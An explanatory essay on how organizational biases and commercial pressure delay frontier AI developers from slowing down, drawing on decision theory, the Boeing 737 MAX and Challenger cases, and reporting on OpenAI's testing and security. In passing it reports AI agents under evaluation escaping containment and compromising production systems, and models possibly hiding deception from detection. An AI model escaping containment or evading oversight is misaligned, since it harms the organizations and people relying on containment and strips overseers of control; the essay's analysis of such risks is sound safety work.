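# Organizational biases that delay recognizing the need to slow frontier AI development

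## What it means to misread a danger signal

Organizational biases are errors of judgment that arise from a group's incentives, its past actions, or the way its members work together. These biases may keep a frontier AI developer from recognizing in time that it should slow down. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Slowing down can mean pausing a training run (the long computation that produces a model), holding back a release, or moving staff and computing power from capability work to safety work. Slowing down costs money, takes time, and may let a rival get ahead, so it is not always the right decision.

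The evidence that would justify slowing development is rarely conclusive. It usually consists of ambiguous danger signals, which are observations that are more likely if a system is dangerous but could also occur if it is safe. A model behaves oddly in a test, but the test may be flawed. A criminal tries to misuse a released model and fails, but he may have failed because he was clumsy rather than because the safeguards held. A model scores just below the level of a dangerous ability at which its developer had promised stronger safeguards, and nobody knows whether a more skilled tester would have got a higher score.

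AI development produces many danger signals that are hard to interpret. An engineer can take a seal out of a rocket and measure how far it has eroded. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fields and concedes that with AI systems, the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behavior is often unclear. Clean results are ambiguous too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) notes that if small models behave deceptively, larger ones may do the same and merely be better at evading detection. Even a plain incident can be interpreted in different ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and compromised production systems in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. The break-in could point to a badly built test environment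 or to models that will break through whatever stands between them and a task, and these interpretations would justify very different decisions about the next training run.

### When a signal should change the decision

Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient for a disease they may not have. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment makes sense, and their reasoning applies here with little change.

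Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads into danger. Let *C* be the cost of slowing for nothing, and *L* the loss from continuing into danger, counting only the part that slowing would have prevented. The developer wastes *C* only if the system is safe, so slowing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Slowing is the better choice when the second figure exceeds the first, which rearranges to

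*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *L*. If *C* is 1 and *L* is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so a developer should slow down even when it thinks the system is 94% likely to be safe. A developer that waits until danger seems more likely than not is using a 50% threshold, which treats a disaster as no worse than a needless delay.

How far a signal should move *p* depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. Multiplying the odds of danger before the signal by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose the developer starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 49, or about 7.5%, which is over the threshold, so the developer should slow. If the developer misreads the ratio as 2, it calculates odds of 2 to 49,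 or about 3.9%, and carries on.

The developer in this example saw the signal, took it as bad news and nearly doubled its estimate of the danger. It still made the wrong decision, and with these numbers any reading below about 2.6 would have led to the same decision.

Repeated signals correct a mild error like this one fairly soon, since a second signal of the same kind, also read as 2, raises the estimate to 7.5%. A heavier discount causes a much longer delay. Suppose independent signals with a true ratio of 4 keep arriving, and the developer reads each one as 1.3. Its estimate crosses the 5% line only at the fourth signal, when a correct reading would have put the danger at about 84%.

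The absence of disaster is very weak evidence that a model is safe, and the mistake is to treat it as strong evidence. Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far in calling any inference from the absence of disaster to safety logically invalid. If a dangerous model would cause visible trouble in one deployment out of ten, and a safe one never would, then a quiet deployment is 0.9 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one, a likelihood ratio that only slightly favors safety.

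No one can measure the quantities in this rule for a frontier model, so people estimate them by feel, which leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking. The rule is also very sensitive to *L*. If *L* includes human extinction, the threshold drops close to zero, and almost any signal would justify stopping. A developer convinced that rivals would run into the same danger anyway will put *L* much lower, because its own slowing would prevent so little. The choice is also seldom just between slowing and continuing. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds, with a range between them in which the doctor should order a test before deciding. Further testing is often sensible for an AI developer too, but it only helps if the developer interprets the new results fairly.

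### Which errors count as bias

A bias here means an error whose direction can be predicted from the organization's interests or history, and many bad outcomes don't involve one.

A developer might correctly estimate the danger at 7.5%, know that this is over its own threshold, and go ahead because the prize is large. That is a gamble rather than a misreading. Another might put *L* at 11 where its critics put it at 19. Its threshold is then about 8.3%, so continuing at 7.5% is consistent with its values, whatever one thinks of them. A third might read a ratio of 4 as 2 because it ran the test only a few times. That is an honest mistake if it was about equally likely to read 8. Honest mistakes fall on both sides of the truth, while biased ones fall mostly on the side that suits the organization or fits what it has done before. A single bad decision is therefore almost never enough to show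 bias, which takes a run of decisions or a comparison with people who had the same evidence and nothing at stake.

Motivated reasoning is the best-studied way that interests distort judgment. People judge evidence by a standard that shifts with the conclusion they want to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and argued that the second works through ordinary thinking. People search their memories for facts and rules that support what they want to believe, find some, and feel that they have been fair. They don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from colleagues.

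She also insisted that people can't believe whatever they like, a limit that those who use the term tend to forget. They need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't construct one, they accept the conclusion they were resisting. This is why ambiguity matters so much. It is much easier to find an innocent explanation for an odd transcript from a test with known flaws than for a model that plainly helped someone build a weapon. The people who built the model are the best placed to come up with such explanations, some of which will be true.

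Some of the experiments that Kunda reviewed bear on how a company might organize its reviews. People who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. Accountability didn't always help. In one study, it made people more likely to weaken their predictions when the experimenters gave them irrelevant information along with the useful kind. Irrelevant detail in a long safety report might have the same effect on reviewers.

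Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from honest prior belief because people mostly want what they already believe to be true. When they resist unwelcome evidence, either could be the cause. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews this problem and describes one attempt to get around it. Celniker and Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, some knowing its results and some not. Both belief and desire affected the ratings. This is decent evidence that desires influence how people judge evidence, though people may have formed their beliefs to suit their desires in the first place.

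Researchers also disagree about what an unbiased reading would be. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two views without choosing between them. One is that it is rational to scrutinize a surprising result more closely than an expected one, and the other is that the quality of evidence has nothing to do with whether anyone likes it. The decision rule helps somewhat. A developer's good record already lowers its starting estimate of danger (2% in the example), so using the same record to shrink the likelihood ratio of a new signal counts it twice. The exception is a record that bears on the test itself. An engineer who has traced ten alarms from one test to the same software fault has good reason to doubt the eleventh.

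### Calculators and believers

The usual explanation for a disaster is that the people in charge knew the risk and took it, but the evidence for this kind of calculation is mixed. In 1984 Kagan and Scholz used the term "amoral calculator" for a manager who breaks rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reviewed the evidence for such calculation in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Some of it is strong. Executives in the heavy electrical equipment industry admitted knowing that their price-fixing was illegal, and Ford documents compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a dollar value for the lives a redesign would save. But a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Most of the research also relies on what people said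 afterwards, because outsiders seldom get to watch such decisions being made.

Vaughan at first suspected misconduct when she read the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. "It looked like you had amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind," she told Columbia Magazine. After studying the archives, she concluded that the launch was a mistake and involved no misconduct. In her account, the engineers sincerely judged the risk acceptable, and the signals that looked unmistakable after the accident had seemed weak, mixed or routine to them before it.

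The distinction affects how to address the problem. Penalties are meant for developers who knowingly weigh the risk, but under the decision rule alone they should also work on those who sincerely believe the risk is low: adding a penalty of 20 to a loss of 19 cuts the threshold from 5% to 2.5%, so the developer who misread the danger as 3.9% would now slow down. Vaughan argues that organizations seldom decide this way. People follow rules and routines, and once they have officially classed a risk as acceptable, they no longer make the calculation that a penalty is meant to change.

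It is not always easy to separate people who knowingly discount a danger signal from people who sincerely believe there is no danger. The economists Bénabou and Tirole, writing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2016, describe motivated beliefs as the product of a trade-off, usually unconscious, between accuracy and desirability. Such beliefs resist evidence but respond to what a person stands to gain or lose by holding them. An executive can sincerely think a model is safe and still think so partly because the belief is profitable. This incentive also makes it predictable that errors will lean toward judging models safe.

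### From psychology to AI companies

These ideas have only recently been applied to AI. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases likely to distort judgments of AI risk, choosing ones that had held up when other psychologists repeated the experiments. It included escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it), the mere-exposure effect (liking something more after being around it), optimism bias (believing you are less at risk than your peers) and the illusion of control. Critch cut the list from the research agenda he was writing because a prospective coauthor feared that AI academics wouldn't know the field, and published it some years later. The biases on it are plausible, but the experiments behind them were not about AI developers, and most concern individuals, who may behave differently inside a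 company with review boards and a legal department.

In their chapter on organizational risks, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies should have to show that a system is safe before they train it, so that the burden of proof doesn't fall on whoever wants to stop. They also present the Challenger disaster as an accident without competitive pressure, which is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's finding that pressure to keep up the launch schedule played a critical part.

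The most useful part of the chapter is an invented story in which a chief risk officer warns that the next model could make serious hacking much easier. The other executives reply that competitors do far less about safety, and the officer, outnumbered, signs off. After the release, a novice uses the model to attack a large bank. He fails, but gets further than any hacker before him, and the company patches the specific trick he used. When the risk officer asks to delay the next, larger model, the chief executive answers, "That's what you said the last time, and it turned out to be fine." The officer resigns, a more agreeable one takes over, and terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

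The story isn't evidence of how often this happens, since its writers chose the ending. It does show that a company can fail at noticing a danger signal, interpreting it or acting on it. The risk officer noticed the problem and raised it, but with a more agreeable successor the company is less likely to notice the next one. The chief executive misinterpreted the bank attack. A novice is more likely to get that far if the model gives dangerous help than if it doesn't, so the attack was evidence that the model gives such help (a likelihood ratio above 1), but he treated it as evidence that it doesn't (a ratio below 1). The officer failed to act at the first meeting, where he read the evidence correctly, said so, and signed anyway. More testing might fix a failure to notice, but it wouldn't have helped the officer, who already had the evidence he needed and lacked the authority to stop the project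 on his own.

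## How commercial pressure shapes the reading of evidence

Commercial pressure to earn money, meet deadlines and keep up with rivals gives managers at a frontier AI developer good reason to hope that a worrying test result is a false alarm. That hope makes motivated reasoning more likely.

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people shift their standard of evidence by asking whether they can believe a conclusion they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. One decent reason is then enough for them to accept the first, and one decent objection is enough to reject the second. Either standard can be sensible. A regulator should demand a lot of evidence before approving a new drug, while a doctor needs very little before sending a patient with chest pain to hospital.

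In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez used a fake medical test to show that people change their standards of evidence to suit their hopes. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. The experimenters told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those given bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

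A developer that double-checks only its bad results can clear a dangerous model without falsifying anything. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 80% of the time, a safe one fails it 20% of the time, and the developer puts the chance of danger at 15% before testing. A single pass should lower that estimate to about 4.2%, just under the 5% threshold in the earlier example. But suppose the model fails, the team suspects a faulty run and repeats the test, and the model passes. If the team counts both runs, they cancel out and the estimate stays at 15%, three times the threshold. If it discards the first run, it arrives at 4.2% and proceeds. Because a dangerous model gets a second chance whenever it fails, it passes 36% of the time instead of 20%.

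Repeating a doubtful test is good practice, but it is a mistake to discard a failed first result without evidence that something went wrong with the test, since nobody would have questioned a pass.

### Experiments on lawsuits and audits

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed the best-known experiments on self-serving judgment in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). They and their colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000, and assigned one student to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a real judge had awarded. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and delay cost them both money. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants', although both sides had read the same file and were offered a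 small cash bonus for a close guess.

A second version of the experiment varied whether students learned which side they were on before or after reading the file. Among those who knew beforehand, the guesses differed by about $18,500 and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who found out afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so most of the bias must have arisen while they were reading. Like the first group, people who work for a frontier developer always know which side they are on before they see the evidence.

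Warning the students about the bias did little good, because they expected to find it in their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%. This result is encouraging, but the students had held their roles for less than an hour, and their careers did not depend on the outcome.

Auditors are a useful comparison for the people who evaluate AI models, because their profession requires them to be impartial. In one study, Don Moore, Max Bazerman and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five descriptions of ambiguous accounting. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and the other half imagined that they worked for another firm doing business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules, even though no real client was paying them.

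These auditors might still have been telling clients what they thought they wanted to hear. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants valued a company on behalf of either its buyer or its seller, then gave a private estimate, earning money if it was objective. The private estimates leaned the same way as the public ones, so the participants apparently believed their own biased figures. In an earlier paper with Philip Tetlock, the same researchers had argued that auditors seldom decide to betray the public, but make a series of small, individually defensible accommodations to a client that add up to something they would never have agreed to all at once.

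Real auditors also have reasons to be strict, such as the risk of lawsuits and of losing their reputation, which these experiments mostly leave out. So we can't use the 30% figure to estimate how biased a working auditor is, let alone an AI evaluator. The experiments do show that professional training doesn't reliably prevent the bias, and that paying people to be accurate doesn't remove it.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judd Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that injury rates at American workplaces were roughly 5% to 15% higher in companies that just met or narrowly beat stock market analysts' profit forecasts than in companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Narrowly meeting a forecast is often a sign that managers strained to reach it, and these companies had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The pattern was weaker where unions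 were stronger.

This is a correlation, and it could have arisen without managers misjudging the danger. They may have known that longer shifts would injure more people, or they may never have thought about it. But it shows another way that pressure can do harm. A company that cuts the time and money it spends on safety will also have less evidence about the danger.

### How Boeing designed the 737 MAX

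Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others, and the House Transportation Committee published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report knowing about the crashes and chose which records to quote, so the warnings stand out far more clearly than they would have at the time.

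The pressure came from Airbus, whose new A320neo threatened Boeing's best-selling plane, the 737. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design that regulators had first certified in 1967. This was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane, and it could save airlines money because pilots who already flew the 737 might not need simulator training. The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding this training was a "design objective". In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

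The new engines made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing wrote software called MCAS that compensated by automatically pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and the pilots would have to recognize the problem and stop it.

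Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The evidence of danger was ambiguous because one slow reaction might be a fluke, but test pilots are highly skilled, and an airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS would probably do worse. Boeing's engineers recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, its customers or their pilots, and Boeing replied that the rules didn't require it to.

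Some of Boeing's conduct looks calculated. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as a new function might bring more regulatory scrutiny and more training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Such deception is fraud, and we don't need Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning to explain it.

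Other exchanges look more like sincere misjudgment. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speeds. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told investigators he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing didn't redo its failure analysis for the stronger version. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. "I don't think this is safety," a colleague replied, except that a pilot could fight the software and gradually end up with the plane badly out of balance, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

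Hours after the MCAS redesign was approved, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

Boeing's senior managers pressed staff to meet the deadline for the 737 MAX. They kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the company gave the chief project engineer stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to schedule. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics. In July 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, argued that the armed forces would have halted production over the problems he was seeing. The general manager replied, by Pierson's account, that "the military is not a profit-making organization", and Boeing continued to increase production.

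The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives, who were supposed to act on the agency's behalf and should have resisted this pressure. Boeing paid them, whereas Moore's auditors had only imagined being paid by the company under review. At least four of the representatives knew about the ten-second result and didn't report it. One had agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. Another asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the plane went into service with that weakness. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

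The FAA had a good reason to delegate to Boeing, whose engineers understood the plane better than anyone at the agency. AI companies have the same advantage over outside evaluators, and Barkett and colleagues argue that it grows with every year of progress because people gain the expertise by building the systems. They also point out that Boeing could measure its new version against five decades of experience with the 737, but no AI developer has a comparable record.

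### The months between the crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than twenty times while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up.

At first there were several plausible explanations for the crash. Lion Air had a poor safety record, with ten earlier accidents, and the European Union had banned it from its airspace between 2007 and 2016. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the plane the day before. On the next flight, another crew encountered the same fault, switched off the motor that was moving the tail, and landed safely. The captain's entry in the maintenance log didn't mention switching off the motor, so the next crew didn't know that this had solved the problem. Anyone who wanted to believe that the plane was basically sound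 could point to the mechanic, the log or the airline, and each had played some part.

The previous day's flight could also have supported the conclusion that the plane was unsafe. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, had recognized the problem and told the crew what to do. The same fault had therefore struck two crews on consecutive days, and the one that survived had been saved by an extra pilot. But the third pilot's role became public only after the second crash, so it would be unfair to assume that everyone who judged the plane safe in November knew about it.

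Boeing and the FAA chose to rely on the pilots. On November 6, Boeing issued a bulletin telling crews to respond to a false sensor reading with an existing emergency procedure, and the next day the FAA made the instructions mandatory. Neither document mentioned the MCAS software. Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later, and many pilots were furious to learn that their planes contained it. The planes kept flying while Boeing began work on a software fix.

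This plan depended on pilots reacting quickly, which Boeing's own test had called into question. The bulletin improved the odds, since crews who had read it knew what kind of fault to expect, but they would still have to recognize it amid a confusing set of alarms, close to the ground.

On December 3, the FAA completed a risk analysis, estimating that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. This figure is a weaker case for grounding the plane than it sounds, because it covered decades of flying by a fleet that Boeing had mostly not built yet, and the FAA expected a fix long before most of that flying took place. The FAA decided that its instructions to pilots would keep the risk acceptable in the meantime.

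Rough arithmetic shows how this could have seemed reasonable. Suppose the estimate of 15 crashes covered 4,000 planes flying for 30 years each. That would be one crash for every 8,000 plane-years. With about 300 planes in service, the chance of another crash within 132 days would be about 1.4%, even without the bulletin. That is a serious risk, equal to about two expected deaths, but an official might in good faith have weighed it against the disruption of grounding every plane.

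But by the same arithmetic, the Lion Air crash itself should have been very unlikely. Boeing had delivered fewer than 250 of the planes by then, most of them recently, and they had flown for perhaps 180 plane-years. At one crash per 8,000 plane-years, the chance of a crash so early was only about 2%. Different assumptions about the fleet would change these figures, but not by enough to make an early crash likely. Either Boeing had been very unlucky, or the true risk was far higher than the estimate. No one could be sure which from a single crash, but the second possibility deserved a lot of weight.

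Boeing said publicly that the plane was safe and that pilots already had a procedure for this kind of failure. When American Airlines pilots pressed for faster action at a meeting in late November, a Boeing vice president told them that the company didn't want to rush out a bad fix. Hasty software changes can introduce new faults, so this was a fair reason to take time over the fix, but not to keep the planes flying in the meantime.

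Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The crash came 132 days after the first accident, and a faulty sensor had again set off MCAS.

It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to bias. No other country's regulator had grounded the plane after the first crash either, and most of them had no commercial interest in protecting Boeing. That suggests the evidence was ambiguous, although foreign regulators relied on the FAA's certification and had seen neither its risk estimate nor Boeing's simulator result. The FAA sold no planes, but the House Transportation Committee blames the agency's failures on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The committee cites cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

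The three days after the second crash are more revealing, because regulators everywhere now had much the same public evidence. China grounded the plane on March 11 and the European Union on March 12, the same day the FAA announced that its review had found no systemic problem and no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, after Canada had done so and new data had shown similarities between the two flights. Barkett and colleagues argue that production pressure gradually shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. The FAA placed the burden there by wanting proof of a link between the crashes before it acted, while the European regulators were willing to ground the plane until they knew more.

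Boeing and the FAA have since maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee largely accepts this and treats it as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

### Testing time and security warnings at OpenAI

Nobody has yet obtained internal records from AI companies comparable to Boeing's. The evidence comes mostly from current and former staff who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

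In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the report's eight sources, a mix of staff and outside testers, attributed the change to competition, including from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said that testers had been given six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

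If that is typical, a clean result after five days is very weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that six months of testing would expose a dangerous ability 90% of the time, that a week would expose it 20% of the time, and that neither ever raises a false alarm. A clean result would then divide the odds of danger by ten after six months, but reduce them by only a fifth after a week. Everyone involved could interpret the week's results fairly and still know very little about the model. Managers would be biased if they then gave those results as much weight as results from the longer tests.

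Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. This may well be true, and a week of automated testing in 2025 could cover more than a week of manual testing in 2022. But automation helps most with dangers that someone already knows how to test for, and the discovery two months into the GPT-4 tests suggests that some dangers take longer to find.

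In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in the New York Times on September 29, 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two employees had written to senior executives because they feared nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. The Hugging Face incident followed months later.

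The journalists had seen the messages, so this is stronger evidence than recollection alone. As described, the executives said that the schedule took priority and didn't claim that the monitoring was adequate. That makes them more like the risk officer's colleagues in Hendrycks's invented story than the Boeing engineer who said "I don't think this is safety". We can't tell from a reply about deadlines whether they considered the risk and accepted it or barely considered it at all.

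The same article, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted in full, gives a small example of a company reacting with hostility to unwelcome evidence. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer wrote back that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and the company paid them $6,500. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes all such reports seriously and fixed the flaws at once, while recognizing "a need to move faster".

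In November 2026, Reuters reported that employees' warnings about security at OpenAI began before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The report, which NDTV reprinted as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, relied on five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had taken their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

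Most of these warnings were about spies and thieves, and a company can protect its secrets poorly but still be careful about what its models do. But three of the sources said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sealed environments in which researchers test new models. Staff often modified these tools without checking whether the changes had created weaknesses. Weaknesses in a test environment make it easier for intruders to get in, and may also make it easier for a model to escape.

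OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, which was a large commitment but came after the attack on Hugging Face. On November 3, OpenAI announced another round of security work and rewards of up to $172,000 for outsiders who find serious flaws, according to a statement reproduced by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

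These accounts are limited because journalists hear much more often from employees whose warnings went unheeded than from those whose managers listened, and nobody has counted the warnings that turned out to be wrong. Commercial pressure also doesn't always determine what a company does. In September 2026, OpenAI took the very expensive precautions of pausing the training of its most advanced models and deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised security concerns. But it took those steps after a series of public incidents, when the danger had become much harder to explain away. The employees' emails came months earlier, when the evidence was still ambiguous, which is when commercial pressure should matter most on Kunda's account.

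### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Outside testers also depend on the companies whose models they test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks, and that they often have to share a single connection with strict limits on use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said, and he thought that the short deadlines and limited access followed from this. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a more generous arrangement, which included early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards, but the company still decides who gets access.

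An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this kind of dependence can matter. The law there required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for being accurate.

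Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was complying. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

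Many of the old readings in Gujarat were probably fabricated, so the experiment is better evidence about incentives than about unconscious bias. The researchers also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Random assignment and central funding would be fairly easy to copy in AI if developers or governments agreed to pay into a common fund. Repeat measurements would be harder to copy. An inspector in Gujarat could get the right answer by putting a second probe in the same chimney, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and both miss what it can do.

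## Normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch

An organization can also misread danger when its people come to accept departures from a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about why NASA kept launching space shuttles even though their booster seals had been coming back damaged for years.

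In Vaughan's account, the process repeats. Engineers find something the designers didn't predict, treat it as a possible danger, and analyze it. They conclude, often with decent evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Their managers review the analysis, sign it, and put the system back into use. When the anomaly recurs without a disaster, it no longer surprises anyone, and it becomes the baseline for judging the next one. A slightly worse anomaly then seems close to normal, although it may be far from what the designers intended.

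The standard can shift without anyone breaking a rule, because each review produces a signed document accepting a certain amount of damage, which the next review can cite. Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough to stop this drift, since an organization can complete every safety check and still be heading for failure.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters, which workers assembled from segments at the launch site, helped lift the shuttle. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The main ring was supposed to hold in the burning gas, and the other was a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

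In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of a joint apart when it should have pushed them together, which loosened their grip on the rings. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the resulting gap was large enough to matter. The two sides were still arguing over how to measure it when Challenger launched on its final flight.

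On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring in a booster joint. This was the first such damage in flight, but the reviews for the next flight didn't mention it. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the backup O-ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so a senior official signed a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. He later told the Rogers Commission that people in the program had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

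After a flight in February 1984, both boosters came back with burned O-rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could never burn away more than 0.090 inches of a ring, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The analysis had a real test behind it, but it also led NASA to treat a defect as expected and acceptable, as long as the burn was shallower than 0.090 inches.

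The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, criticized this reasoning in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He explained that the formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data. Some of the measurements were twice as high as the curve, so damage twice as deep as predicted would have been no surprise. Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in tests. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through, engineers would say the design had failed rather than claim a safety factor of three.

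On January 24, 1985, NASA launched a shuttle with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest of any launch so far. In two joints, gas got past the primary O-ring and blackened the grease behind it, and for the first time heat reached a backup O-ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". By the time Thiokol's 18 pages of analysis reached NASA's top-level review, they had been cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

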